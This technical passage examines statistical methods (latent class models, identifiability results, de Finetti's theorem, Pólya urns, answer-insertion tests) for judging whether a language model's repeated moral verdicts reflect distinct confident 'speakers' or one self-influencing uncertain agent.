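A latent class model has K classes. Class 1 supplies a share w₁ of the conversations, class 2 a share w₂, and so on. Each class has its own probability of answering "permissible" to each dilemma. The model assumes local independence, so within a class these probabilities simply multiply. Bowers and Culpepper (2023), in *Domain Latent Class Models*, give the general formula, which amounts to

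P(pattern) = w₁ × P(pattern in class 1) + w₂ × P(pattern in class 2) + …

In one example, two classes of conversations have weights 0.7 and 0.3. The model approves of each act with probability 0.95 in the larger class and 0.05 in the smaller. All three verdicts are then "permissible" with probability 0.7 × 0.95³ + 0.3 × 0.05³ = 0.600. The model approves of each act in 68% of conversations. The table compares this model with one that approves of each act at the same rate but answers every question independently.

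| Verdicts in one conversation | Two classes | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three permissible | 0.600 | 0.314 |
| Two permissible | 0.097 | 0.444 |
| One permissible | 0.046 | 0.209 |
| All three impermissible | 0.257 | 0.033 |

The model also gives the probability that a particular conversation belongs to each class. A conversation with two approvals and one objection has a 98% chance of coming from the larger class. With one approval and two objections, the chance is 11%.

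A probability of 0.95 could describe a speaker who is slightly unsure, or one who is certain but gives the wrong word one time in twenty. *Latent Class Models for Monotone and Nonmonotone Dichotomous Items* (Formann, 1993) reviews models of the second case, in which each type of respondent has an ideal pattern of answers and sometimes departs from it. These are all latent class models with restrictions on the probabilities.

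### What the accounts predict

| Account | Number of classes | Probability of "permissible" within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Confident speakers | Several | Near 0 or 1 |
| Several unsure speakers | Several | Middling |
| Uncertain agent, fresh draws | One | Middling |
| Uncertain agent, one theory per conversation | Several | Near 0 or 1 |

The confident speakers and the one-theory agent have identical entries, as they did with two dilemmas, and adding more dilemmas cannot distinguish them. Latent class analysis can provide evidence only against an agent that makes a new draw for each verdict.

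### Finding the classes

Researchers usually estimate the weights and probabilities by expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing who belongs where and updating the description of each class:

1. Choose starting values for the weights and probabilities.
2. For each conversation, calculate the probability that it belongs to each class, given its verdicts.
3. Set each class's weight to its average probability over all conversations. Set its probability of approving an act to the share of approvals among its conversations, counting each conversation in proportion to how probably it belongs there.
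4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Suppose the fit in the three-dilemma example starts with equal class weights and approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A conversation with three approvals then belongs to the first class with probability 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. After one round, the first class has a weight of 0.60 and an approval probability of 0.85, and the second class has an approval probability of 0.43. After three rounds, these three figures are 0.66, 0.97 and 0.12, and they eventually settle at 0.70, 0.95 and 0.05.

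Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. If both classes start with the same probabilities, every conversation fits both equally well, so the classes never separate. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), a study of how people learn with chatbots, uses software that combines the procedure with a second optimization method. This still doesn't guarantee the best solution, so researchers restart from many random values and check that they keep reaching the same answer.

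That check becomes harder to pass as the number of classes grows. *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025) reports this pattern in data on 567 people. Of the runs that converged, 96 of 98 found the best solution with two classes, 18 of 40 with four, and only 1 of 37 with five. A set of five "speakers" found in only one of 37 runs would be a poor basis for any claim about a language model.

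### How many dilemmas it takes

The best-fitting solution is useful only if no other parameter values fit equally well. With K classes and J yes/no dilemmas, the model has K − 1 free weights and KJ approval probabilities, for a total of K − 1 + KJ unknowns. The data supply 2ᴶ − 1 free pattern frequencies, because the 2ᴶ frequencies must add up to 1.

A model with two classes and two dilemmas has five unknowns, but the data supply only three free frequencies. If the researcher asks only about killing and torture, the same frequencies could come from class weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with approval probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, or from weights of 0.65 and 0.35 with probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.12.

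A third dilemma settles it, with seven unknowns and seven frequencies. Let d be the difference between the two classes' approval probabilities, which is 0.9 for every act in the example. The covariance between any two verdicts is w₁w₂d² = 0.1701. The third dilemma adds a three-way version of the covariance, the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from 0.68, which is w₁w₂(w₂ − w₁)d³ = −0.0612. Dividing the three-way figure by the covariance gives (w₂ − w₁)d = −0.36. Since the weights add up to 1, it follows that

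d² = (−0.36)² + 4 × 0.1701 = 0.81

So d is 0.9, w₂ − w₁ is −0.4, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Taking d as −0.9 would only swap the classes' arbitrary names.

Recovering the unknowns requires at least as many free frequencies as unknowns, but that isn't always enough. A model with three classes and four dilemmas has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, yet the statistician Leo Goodman showed in 1974 that the frequencies don't determine the unknowns. The distributions the model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so the 14 unknowns can always change in some way that leaves every pattern frequency the same.

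The missing dimensions come from constraints on the pattern frequencies. If we split the four dilemmas into two pairs, we can arrange the 16 frequencies in a 4 × 4 table, with one pair's answers as rows and the other pair's as columns. Each class contributes a table whose rows are all multiples of one another, and a sum of three such tables always has a determinant of zero. The three ways to pair off the dilemmas give two independent constraints, leaving 15 − 2 = 13 dimensions.

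The battery in the previous section is such a case, with four questions and three moral theories. Its answers could show that something links the verdicts but could not determine the weights and probabilities of three unrestricted classes.

Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes give a general rule in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. They prove that K classes are identifiable from

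2 × (log₂ K, rounded up) + 1

yes/no questions, for almost all values of the weights and probabilities. They do this by sorting the questions into three bundles and treating each bundle as a single question with more possible answers. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal then applies. In typical cases it requires the three bundles' contributions to add up to at least 2K + 2, where a bundle contributes its number of possible answers or K, whichever is smaller. With three classes, five questions in bundles of two, two and one contribute 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is just enough. Four questions contribute at most 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

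Repeating one dilemma within a conversation is less informative than asking different ones. With repeats, each of the K classes has only one approval probability, so there are 2K − 1 unknowns: K approval probabilities and K − 1 free class shares. Because n repeats supply only n free frequencies for the number of approvals, at least 2K − 1 repeats are needed. That many is also enough, according to a 1963 result that Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) cite in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*.

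| Classes | Repeats of one dilemma | Different dilemmas that suffice | Unknowns with different dilemmas | Free pattern frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 23 | 31 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 | 63 | 127 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 | 159 | 511 |

These numbers apply when the researcher already knows K and has unlimited data. With 2K repeats, the researcher no longer needs to know K in advance, because no mixture with a different number of classes could give the same frequencies. In practice, though, the model may copy its earlier answer when a question is repeated, which breaks local independence.

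### When firm speakers are the exception

A result that holds for "almost all values" may fail for fully confident speakers. A randomly chosen set of probabilities has no chance of being an exception, but these speakers' probabilities are all exactly 0 or 1, and exceptions can occur at those values.

In the earlier battery, strict prohibitions and the consent theory gave the same verdicts on three questions and differed only on whether a doctor may end a dying patient's life at the patient's request. Suppose 70% of conversations follow the best outcome, 20% strict prohibitions and 10% consent. A model with two classes then fits the results as well as a model with three. One class, with a weight of 0.7, follows the best outcome. The other, with a weight of 0.3, merges strict prohibitions and consent. It always gives their shared verdicts on the three questions, and it approves of ending the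 patient's life with probability 1/3.

Latent class analysis cannot distinguish two firm speakers whose moral theories disagree about only one dilemma from one speaker who is unsure about that dilemma. Adding a second dilemma on which the theories disagree would solve this. The firm speakers would give only two of the four possible combinations of answers to those dilemmas, while one speaker who was unsure about each dilemma separately would give all four. Researchers should therefore choose a set of dilemmas in which every pair of theories disagrees at least twice.

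### One speaker for every pattern

If the number of speakers is unlimited, confident speakers can explain any joint distribution of verdicts. Each pattern of verdicts across the dilemmas can have its own speaker, who always gives that pattern and appears as often as the pattern does. Every speaker is then certain about every dilemma, and together they reproduce the data exactly.

This works even for the model that judges each act independently and approves 68% of the time. Eight confident speakers produce the same frequencies. One approves of all three acts and appears in 31.4% of conversations. Three approve of two acts and appear in 14.8% each. Three approve of only one act and appear in 7.0% each. The last disapproves of all three and appears in 3.3%. Matching the frequencies for J dilemmas never takes more than 2ᴶ such speakers.

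Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible*, arrived at the general result while studying hidden causes in physics. They showed that an unobserved common cause can account for the correlations between several yes/no quantities if and only if the quantities have a joint distribution. Accounting for the correlations means that the quantities are independent once the cause is fixed. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, adds that the cause can always be deterministic, so that it settles every outcome. Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, extend the equivalence to continuous quantities.

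The condition can fail in quantum physics, where experimenters can't measure some quantities together and a joint distribution may not exist. Answers to a set of dilemmas always meet it, because each conversation contains an answer to every question. We can therefore always posit a hidden cause that determines the answers, and we could describe that cause as a confident speaker.

The confident-speakers account thus makes a testable claim about different dilemmas only if it limits the speakers in advance, for example by limiting their number. A model with two classes and ten dilemmas has 21 unknowns to fit 1,023 free frequencies, so most conceivable results would contradict it. An account that allows 1,024 speakers for the same dilemmas could fit any result.

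Another way is to limit what the speakers may believe. The test of whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain a person's choices had content because it excluded speakers whose preferences went in circles. For moral verdicts, a researcher could write down the patterns that particular theories require and allow each speaker to slip with a small probability. With three theories and one shared slip rate, the four-question battery has only three unknowns: two weights and the slip rate. These restrictions also avoid Goodman's problem.

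The slip rate needs a limit too. Someone who departs from a theory 5% of the time may still count as sure, but at 40% the theory predicts their answers poorly. Formann describes an extension with an added class of respondents who follow none of the ideal patterns. For a language model, that class could stand for an agent that draws each verdict afresh, and its weight would estimate the share of conversations that no listed theory explains. A large weight could also mean that the researcher had left out a theory.

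The one-speaker-per-pattern argument doesn't work when the same dilemma is repeated. A speaker who approves of the killing, then condemns it two questions later, isn't sure about it, so a confident speaker would answer consistently, apart from slips. But a model that copies its earlier answers would also give the same answer each time.

### Answers that influence one another

Local independence is the assumption most likely to fail for a language model, and when it fails, the analysis finds classes that look like speakers. For example, the answers might come from one uncertain agent, with no speakers or moral theory behind them. The agent has a credence of 0.7 that each act is permissible. It draws its first verdict at random, and on each later question it repeats its previous verdict with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws again.

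With the three hostage dilemmas, this agent approves of everything in 62% of conversations and of nothing in 22%. A latent class analysis with unlimited data would fit two classes perfectly:

| Class | Weight | Killing | Torture | Kidnapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

These two classes only record the verdict on torture, which came second, although they look like two speakers with fairly firm and opposite opinions. Once that verdict is fixed, the ones before and after it are independent, exactly as local independence requires. Since three dilemmas identify two classes, there is no other two-class solution. If every later verdict depended on the first verdict instead of the previous one, two classes would fit any number of dilemmas.

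Surveys of people have a milder version of the problem. Bowers and Culpepper point out that two questions may overlap, so that people in the same class still give related answers to them. Adding enough classes always removes this dependence, since there could be one class for every possible pattern of answers, but the resulting model fits noise and is hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a single pair of dependent questions doubles the number of classes required.

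They recommend combining dependent questions, so that two yes/no questions become one question with four possible answers. Their model searches for which questions to combine. This would help with a pair of nearly identical dilemmas. It helps less when every verdict in a conversation may depend on all the earlier ones, because combining all the questions into one would leave no separate answers from which to find classes.

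Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, provide direct evidence of how far dependence can mislead the analysis of a language model's output. They had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning problems agreed with a reference answer. They collected ten judgments of each item, using three prompts and two sets of items, which gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and set. They then used a standard two-class analysis to estimate how often each model accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and checked the estimates against human labels.

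The analysis underestimated the total error rate in all 42 cases, typically by 0.31. This total is the sum of the rates of the two kinds of error, so random guessing would give 1. The 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true rate. Repeated judgments of an item were so strongly correlated that most items received nearly all acceptances or nearly all rejections. The two-class model could fit this pattern only with error rates near zero in both classes.

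In this setting, unlike the hostage case, the classes were the true labels of the items, not speakers, and the dependence arose because some items were consistently harder to judge than others. But the mistake still matters for moral verdicts, because ignoring correlations within a class pushes the estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the confident-speakers account predicts they will be. Finding classes with such extreme probabilities is therefore weak evidence for that account unless the researcher has ruled out those correlations.

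Collecting more judgments of each item doesn't remove the bias. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.90 within items, the standard analysis underestimated the error rate by about 0.22, whether there were three judgments of each item or twenty. Zhang and Martinez therefore added a parameter for the correlation. Their model gave much better results when correlations were moderate, but at 0.90 it still underestimated the error rate by about 0.19. It also needs more judgments of each item. Three are enough to identify two classes under local independence, but five are needed when the correlation is unknown, even for typical parameter values.

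### A sliding scale that looks like types

Conversations could also differ by degree, without any distinct speakers. An agent might be a little more permissive in one conversation than in another, depending on which considerations happened to come up first.

Suppose that each conversation has its own approval probability q, which applies to all three hostage dilemmas, and that q is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7. Two equally common classes with approval probabilities of 0.527 and 0.873 produce exactly the same eight pattern frequencies, because these depend only on the averages of q, q² and q³, and two classes are enough to match all three.

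The same thing happens in the Rasch model, where people differ along a continuous scale and questions differ in easiness. Andrich notes in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis* that this model applies local independence to individual people instead of classes. Bruce Lindsay, Clifford Clogg and John Grego showed in 1991 that about (J + 1)/2 classes can replace a continuous distribution in a Rasch model with J questions. That means two classes for three dilemmas and about six for ten. If a researcher keeps finding more classes as they add dilemmas, a continuous scale may be the better explanation.

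The pattern of approval across classes is another clue to whether they differ only in permissiveness. If they do, a class that approves more of the killing also approves more of the torture and of everything else. But one moral theory can permit the killing and forbid refusing to kill one person to save five, while another forbids the killing and permits the refusal. Classes that differ in this way are harder to explain with a single scale, though two or three scales could still produce them.

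### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of unknowns) × ln(number of conversations) − 2 ln(likelihood)

We choose the model with the lowest value. In the three-dilemma example with 1,000 conversations, the two-class model has four more unknowns than the one-class model, which adds a penalty of 4 × 6.9 = 27.6. Its better fit lowers the other term by about 1,400, so the two-class model is clearly preferred.

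Firm speakers are much harder to detect when they are rare. In the earlier case, 10% of speakers always approve and the rest approve with probability 2/3. With 1,000 conversations, adding a second class improves the fit by only about 10, and BIC selects one class. Selecting two would take about 4,000 conversations. A one-class result can therefore occur even when there are firm speakers, if the sample is too small to detect them.

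Bootstrap tests compare K classes with K + 1 more directly. The researcher fits both models to the real data and records how much the extra class improves the fit. They then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted K-class model and measure the same improvement in each. If the improvement is rarely as large as in the real data, the extra class is fitting more than noise. The usual tables for the likelihood-ratio test don't apply here, because the K-class model is the larger model with one class given zero weight, and that class's approval probabilities can then take any value without changing the fit.

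Other rules are more lenient. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which groups people by their worries about AI, treats an extra class as supported if either of two tests is significant. It also compares the number of distinct answer patterns observed with the number possible, which is sensible when there are many questions. Twenty yes/no dilemmas have more than a million possible answer patterns, so most would never occur in 1,000 conversations.

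All these methods measure how well a model describes the answers. If answers within a conversation influence one another, any of these methods will support extra classes when the sample is large enough, because the extra classes describe the answers better than fewer classes would.

### Latent class studies of model output

The largest such study of text from a language model is *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (Song and Hong, 2026), which analyzed a million descriptions, released by NVIDIA, of imaginary Koreans. Song and Hong recorded which of five activities each description mentioned: watching videos, sharing content on social media, gaming, reading digital publications and listening to audio.

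Five yes/no items have 31 free pattern frequencies. The researchers ruled out a six-class model because it would have 35 unknowns, and they used a five-class model, which has 29, only as a check. This left four as the largest number of classes in the main analysis, which is also the largest number that Allman, Matias and Rhodes's theorem covers with five items.

BIC was lowest for four classes, but the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes unknowns less, was lowest for five. Only one of many random starts reached the best five-class solution, and its smallest class held 0.8% of the personas. Significance tests didn't help choose the number of classes, because with a million records every additional class was significant. Song and Hong had expected this and had decided beforehand to give more weight to whether a new class showed a new combination of activities. They did not run a bootstrap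 test, which their software doesn't support for data in this form.

| Class | Share of personas | Videos | Social media | Gaming | Reading | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing-centered | 20.8% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reading-centered | 3.8% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Listening-centered | 2.1% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Few mentions | 73.3% | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

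The four classes reproduced the data very closely. Expected and observed counts differed by a total of 675 in a million records, compared with 8,602 for three classes. The researchers warn that the classes "do not guarantee that discrete groups exist". Only 9% of the personas mentioned two or more activities, so there was little information about which activities occurred together. The number of classes also depended on how the researchers interpreted the text. When they counted only unambiguous names of services, mentions of listening almost disappeared and three classes had the best BIC.

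The study shows that latent class analysis can handle a language model's output at scale, but it doesn't test whether different speakers answer identical prompts. Each persona came with an age, sex, occupation and region, and these attributes were related to what its description mentioned. Among personas under 30, 49% mentioned an activity other than watching videos, against 2% of those aged 70 or over. Some of the association between activities therefore came from details attached to the personas. Age seemed to make a difference even within the estimated classes, since 18% of personas under 30 mentioned gaming, compared with the 11% expected under the latent class model.

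Researchers have also used latent classes as a benchmark for simulated respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted a two-class model to human survey answers. It covered the real respondents better than independent draws did, but not as well as their copula.

Several studies apply similar methods to many models at once. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025) gave models 640 statements about authority, equality, individual freedom and fate. It used latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for continuous scores, and chose six profiles by BIC. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash shared a profile that favored institutional authority, while Phi-4 was the only model in a more neutral profile. Each respondent was a whole model, so the six "personas" describe differences between models, not between samples from one model.

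*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that models' individual answers varied a good deal even though their averages hardly did. It compared the questionnaire answers of 50 models, and three of the items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of the 139 pairs with valid answers. On a set of 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, each model's average was very stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between the two versions. Looking for speakers in the variation between individual answers would require many complete sets of answers from the same model, with the same prompt each time.

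## What does exchangeability show about the two accounts?

A latent class analyst has to decide how many speakers there may be and how much they may waver. A theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 seems to make these decisions unnecessary. It assumes only that the order of repeated answers to one question makes no difference, and derives from this a hidden probability behind the answers.

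Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 conversations and asks a model the hostage question repeatedly in each. The answers are exchangeable if every ordering of the same answers is equally probable. For example, two "permissible" verdicts and one "impermissible" can come in three orders, which should occur about equally often across the conversations. Exchangeable answers may still depend on one another. A model that has answered "permissible" nine times may be more likely to do so a tenth time.

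### De Finetti's theorem

For an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no answers, there is exactly one distribution of a number q, between 0 and 1, that gives every particular list of n answers with k "permissible" the probability

average of qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The answers behave as if someone drew q at the start of the conversation and then tossed a coin with that bias for each answer. Over a long conversation, the share of "permissible" answers settles at q. Conversely, any such mixture of coins is exchangeable, because the formula depends only on the count k and not on the order of the answers.

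On the confident-speakers account, q is 1 in 70% of conversations and 0 in the rest. For an agent that draws afresh for each answer, q is always 0.7. A researcher could easily tell the two apart with 100 answers from each of 1,000 conversations. Confident speakers would give 100 approvals in about 700 conversations and none in about 300, while the agent would give between 61 and 79 in nearly all of them. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make the general point that the distribution of q can be identified from whole sequences but not from single answers.

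Even if we know the distribution of q, q could describe either the speaker who happens to be answering or the moral theory that one uncertain agent has drawn for this conversation. De Finetti thought q need not describe anything real. He took probabilities to be degrees of belief, and used the theorem to explain why people who think order doesn't matter will reason as if there were an unknown objective chance, whether or not there is one.

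A conversation with a language model can't have its own q before the first answer, because every conversation starts from the same state. If the conversations later settle at different shares of "permissible", the answers sampled along the way must have caused the difference.

### Two readings of the same correlation

If q varies between conversations, repeated answers within a conversation are correlated. Researchers in two fields interpret such correlations in opposite ways.

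Some researchers train neural networks to predict several labels at once. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. People may be evenly divided over the drawing, or they may all agree and the network may not have learned which animal they see. Predicting two labels together can distinguish these cases, while predicting only one can't. If people are divided, knowing the first label doesn't help the network predict the second. If they agree and the network only lacks data, it can infer the second label from the first.

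Their networks take an extra random input. For each value of that input, the probability of a set of labels is the product of the labels' separate probabilities, and the overall probability is the average of these products over the input's values. Replacing the random input with classes gives the latent class formula. The table applies the two readings to pairs of verdicts on the hostage question.

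| Pairs of verdicts | Latent class reading | Joint prediction reading |
|---|---|---|
| 70% both "permissible", 30% both "impermissible" | Two kinds of respondent, both firm | One predictor that doesn't know which verdict people give |
| 49% both "permissible", 42% one of each, 9% both "impermissible" | One kind of respondent, who wavers | One predictor that knows 70% of people say "permissible" |

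The readings differ because a divided public produces uncorrelated labels in the rabbit example, where each label comes from a new person, but correlated answers in a survey, where the same person gives both answers in a pair.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the first reading into a method. They compare a model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking, so the amount a model changes its prediction after seeing one answer indicates how much it doesn't know. They train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. Then they present the model's own guess as though an expert had given it, and calculate

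p × (probability of the same answer after seeing it − p)

Suppose a model trained in this way gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7, and raises it to 0.8 after seeing one "permissible" answer. Multiplying the first probability by the increase gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is the covariance between the two answers. Johnson and colleagues prove that, if the model's predictions about pairs of answers are calibrated (correct on average), this covariance equals the variance of the true answer probabilities across the questions that the model can't tell apart.

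An example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the two readings can both be right. A model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-rays given this prediction might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases. With two independent opinions per scan, doctors disagree about half the time in the first case and never in the second. The correlation between opinions in the second case comes from real differences between scans, and it also measures the model's failure to detect those differences.

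Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, also use both readings. They train a language model on the answers of many students or poll respondents, then use it to choose the most informative questions for a new person. Correlated answers reflect something stable about that person, and they also let the model reduce its uncertainty about them. The uncertainty is the model's. Wang and colleagues treat a student's indecision between two answers as random noise, which further questions won't remove.

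This makes "uncertainty" a misleading word for connecting the two literatures. An agent with a credence of 0.7 that draws each verdict independently would show no ignorance by Johnson and colleagues' measure, because seeing one verdict doesn't change its probability for the next, whereas a mixture of confident speakers would show a great deal. The measure concerns uncertainty about which answers will come, and an agent can know that its answers will split 70/30 and still be unsure about the killing.

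### What each reading assumes

The latent class reading assumes that the same respondent gives both answers and that the first doesn't influence the second. Johnson and colleagues' reading assumes that the two answers in each training pair are independent given the question. Any correlation in the model's predictions must then come from something the model hasn't learned.

Someone who states an opinion twice on the same page usually states the same opinion both times, so ordinary text doesn't consist of independent pairs. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove that in the extreme case, where every training pair contains the same answer twice, the covariance measures the total spread of the answers and no longer isolates the model's ignorance. Suppose a model learned from writers who each stated their verdict on the hostage case twice, and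 70% of them approved. It would predict a covariance of 0.21, the largest possible for that split, even if it knew exactly how opinion divided.

The effect of an earlier answer therefore depends on what a model has learned in training about repeats. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tests this with a small model trained on artificial questions with two possible answers. Some questions always had the same answer, others had a new random answer each time, and a marker in each question showed which kind it was. Without an earlier answer in the prompt, the model gave both answers about the same probability on one example of each kind. The researchers expected the model to copy an earlier answer only for questions with a fixed answer, because copying would not improve its predictions on the random ones.

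A language model that answers the hostage question twice satisfies neither assumption, and its verdicts could be correlated simply because the first influenced the second.

### An urn that influences itself

The mathematician George Pólya devised a simple model of such influence. An urn contains seven balls marked "permissible" and three marked "impermissible". Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball with the same mark. Each draw makes the same result slightly more likely next time.

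The first draw is "permissible" with probability 7/10. If it is, the urn then has eight such balls out of eleven, so the chance of two "permissible" draws in a row is

0.7 × 8/11 = 0.509

The draws are exchangeable. The probability of drawing two "permissible" verdicts and then one "impermissible" is (7 × 8 × 3) / (10 × 11 × 12) = 0.127. The other two orders only rearrange the numbers in the numerator, so each has the same probability.

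By de Finetti's theorem, some process with a hidden probability must be equivalent to the urn. That process draws the hidden probability, q, from a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.0191. Two answers are then both "permissible" with probability 0.7² + 0.0191 = 0.509, and every longer list of answers also has the same probability as in the urn. But the urn has no hidden probability at the start. Every urn starts with the same ten balls, and its long-run share of "permissible" depends on the early draws.

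Adding more balls after each draw makes the influence stronger.

| Balls added after each draw | Two "permissible" in a row | Covariance | Equivalent distribution of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 0 | Always 0.7 |
| 1 | 50.9% | 0.019 | Beta(7, 3) |
| 10 | 59.5% | 0.105 | Beta(0.7, 0.3) |
| 90 | 67.9% | 0.189 | Beta(0.078, 0.033) |
| No limit | 70.0% | 0.21 | 1 in 70% of cases, otherwise 0 |

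In the last row, an undecided agent picks its first verdict at random and then always repeats it, which gives exactly the answers that confident speakers would. For any amount of repetition between the first and last rows, some mixture of speakers would also give the same answers as the agent, though most of those speakers would be somewhat unsure.

Training on sources that really differ can produce this kind of influence. Suppose a model learns to predict sequences of tosses from many coins whose biases follow a Beta(7, 3) distribution. After k heads in n tosses, the best prediction for the next toss is (7 + k) / (10 + n), which is also the share of "permissible" balls in the urn after k "permissible" draws out of n. When the trained model generates its own sequence, it treats each toss it has sampled as evidence about the coin, so it behaves like the urn.

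Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on coin sequences of this sort. To find out which biases it had learned to expect, they had it generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens without a prompt and estimated a hidden bias from the share of each symbol in each sequence. They compared the distribution of these estimates with the distribution of biases behind the training data. The training sequences came from coins with different biases, but the transformer generated its sequences without any coin. If a language model learned about moral disagreement in the same way, its repeated verdicts could vary like those of many people even though each run began with the same mixture of possibilities.

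### Contagion or different people

Statisticians found this ambiguity in accident records. Some factory workers have many more accidents than expected by chance. One accident may make another more likely, which statisticians call contagion, or some workers may have been more accident-prone all along. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that both explanations can produce the same distribution of accident counts, so a good fit to that distribution is not evidence for one over the other.

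In 1981, the economist James Heckman took up the related problem of why people who were unemployed one year are more likely to be unemployed the next. Unemployment may itself damage their prospects, an effect economists call state dependence. Or they may have had poorer prospects in both years, so the first spell of unemployment only appears to cause the second.

An outside change to someone's history can distinguish state dependence from lasting differences between people. If a factory closes and lays off workers regardless of their abilities, state dependence predicts that these workers will later have more trouble finding jobs than similar workers elsewhere. If only lasting differences matter, the closure should make no difference once the workers have had time to find new jobs.

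Self-influence in a language model is a form of state dependence. A researcher can change a model's history by writing an earlier answer into the conversation, which is much easier than changing a worker's history.

### Inserting an answer

Suppose a researcher starts 1,000 conversations with the hostage question, inserts "permissible" as the model's first answer each time, and asks the question again. If each conversation had its own confident speaker who ignored the inserted answer, about 700 of the second answers would be "permissible". An agent that behaved like the urn with one added ball would answer "permissible" about 727 times, and one that always repeated itself would do so all 1,000 times.

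This looks like a decisive test, but we can work out its result in advance. A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from the text in its context. That text contains the question, the word "permissible" and the question again, whether the model sampled the word or the researcher inserted it. Hence

P(second answer | first answer inserted) = P(second answer | same first answer sampled)

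If a second "permissible" follows 90% of sampled "permissible" answers, it will also follow 90% of inserted ones. Under this test, the whole correlation between the two answers will therefore always count as what Heckman calls state dependence.

This rules out a speaker who exists apart from the transcript and would have kept to a different opinion. It doesn't rule out speakers who exist only through the text, because on that version, the word "permissible" makes an approving speaker more probable no matter who wrote it. An uncertain agent that tries to be consistent would respond the same way. The test can measure how strongly an earlier verdict affects a later one, but both accounts are compatible with an effect of any size.

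The equality holds only if the two contexts are identical, so the inserted answer must consist of the same tokens and appear as the assistant's own turn. A verdict attributed to the user could have a different effect.

Retained reasoning is a more important exception. In the earlier example, 60% of answers opened with the hostages' lives, and all of these ended in "permissible". The other 40% opened with the wrongness of killing, and a quarter of these ended in "permissible". Suppose the reasoning stays in the model's context and the second verdict depends only on that reasoning, with the same probabilities as the first.

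Of 1,000 conversations, 600 reach "permissible" after the first opening and 100 after the second. Among these 700, the second verdict is also "permissible" in 600 + 25 = 625, or 89%. If the researcher instead writes "permissible" as the first verdict in all 1,000 conversations and leaves the reasoning unchanged, the second verdict is "permissible" in 600 + 100 = 700, or 70%. The gap between 89% and 70% shows that something besides the first verdict links the two answers.

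The gap comes from the reasoning, which is also text, and it disappears if the researcher copies the reasoning along with the verdict. A commercial service that hides the reasoning could prevent this, and the researcher might then mistake the effect of unseen text for that of a speaker with a lasting opinion. Visible reasoning is consistent with both accounts.

### When the order matters

Confident speakers, an agent that draws a theory afresh for each answer, and an agent that draws one theory per conversation all give exchangeable answers to a repeated question. If a model's answers aren't exchangeable, all three of these simple versions are wrong, so the result wouldn't favor one over another.

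The agent from the last section that repeats its previous verdict with probability 0.8, and otherwise draws again, is a good example. On three different dilemmas, its verdicts looked exactly like those of two speakers. If a researcher asks it the hostage question three times, 1,000 conversations should contain about the following numbers of each order:

| Order of verdicts | Conversations |
|---|---|
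| Permissible, permissible, impermissible | 39 |
| Impermissible, permissible, permissible | 39 |
| Permissible, impermissible, permissible | 6 |

The last order is rare because the agent has to change its verdict twice to produce it. Repeating a question can therefore reveal some kinds of self-influence that posing different dilemmas can't, but not the kind in the urn.

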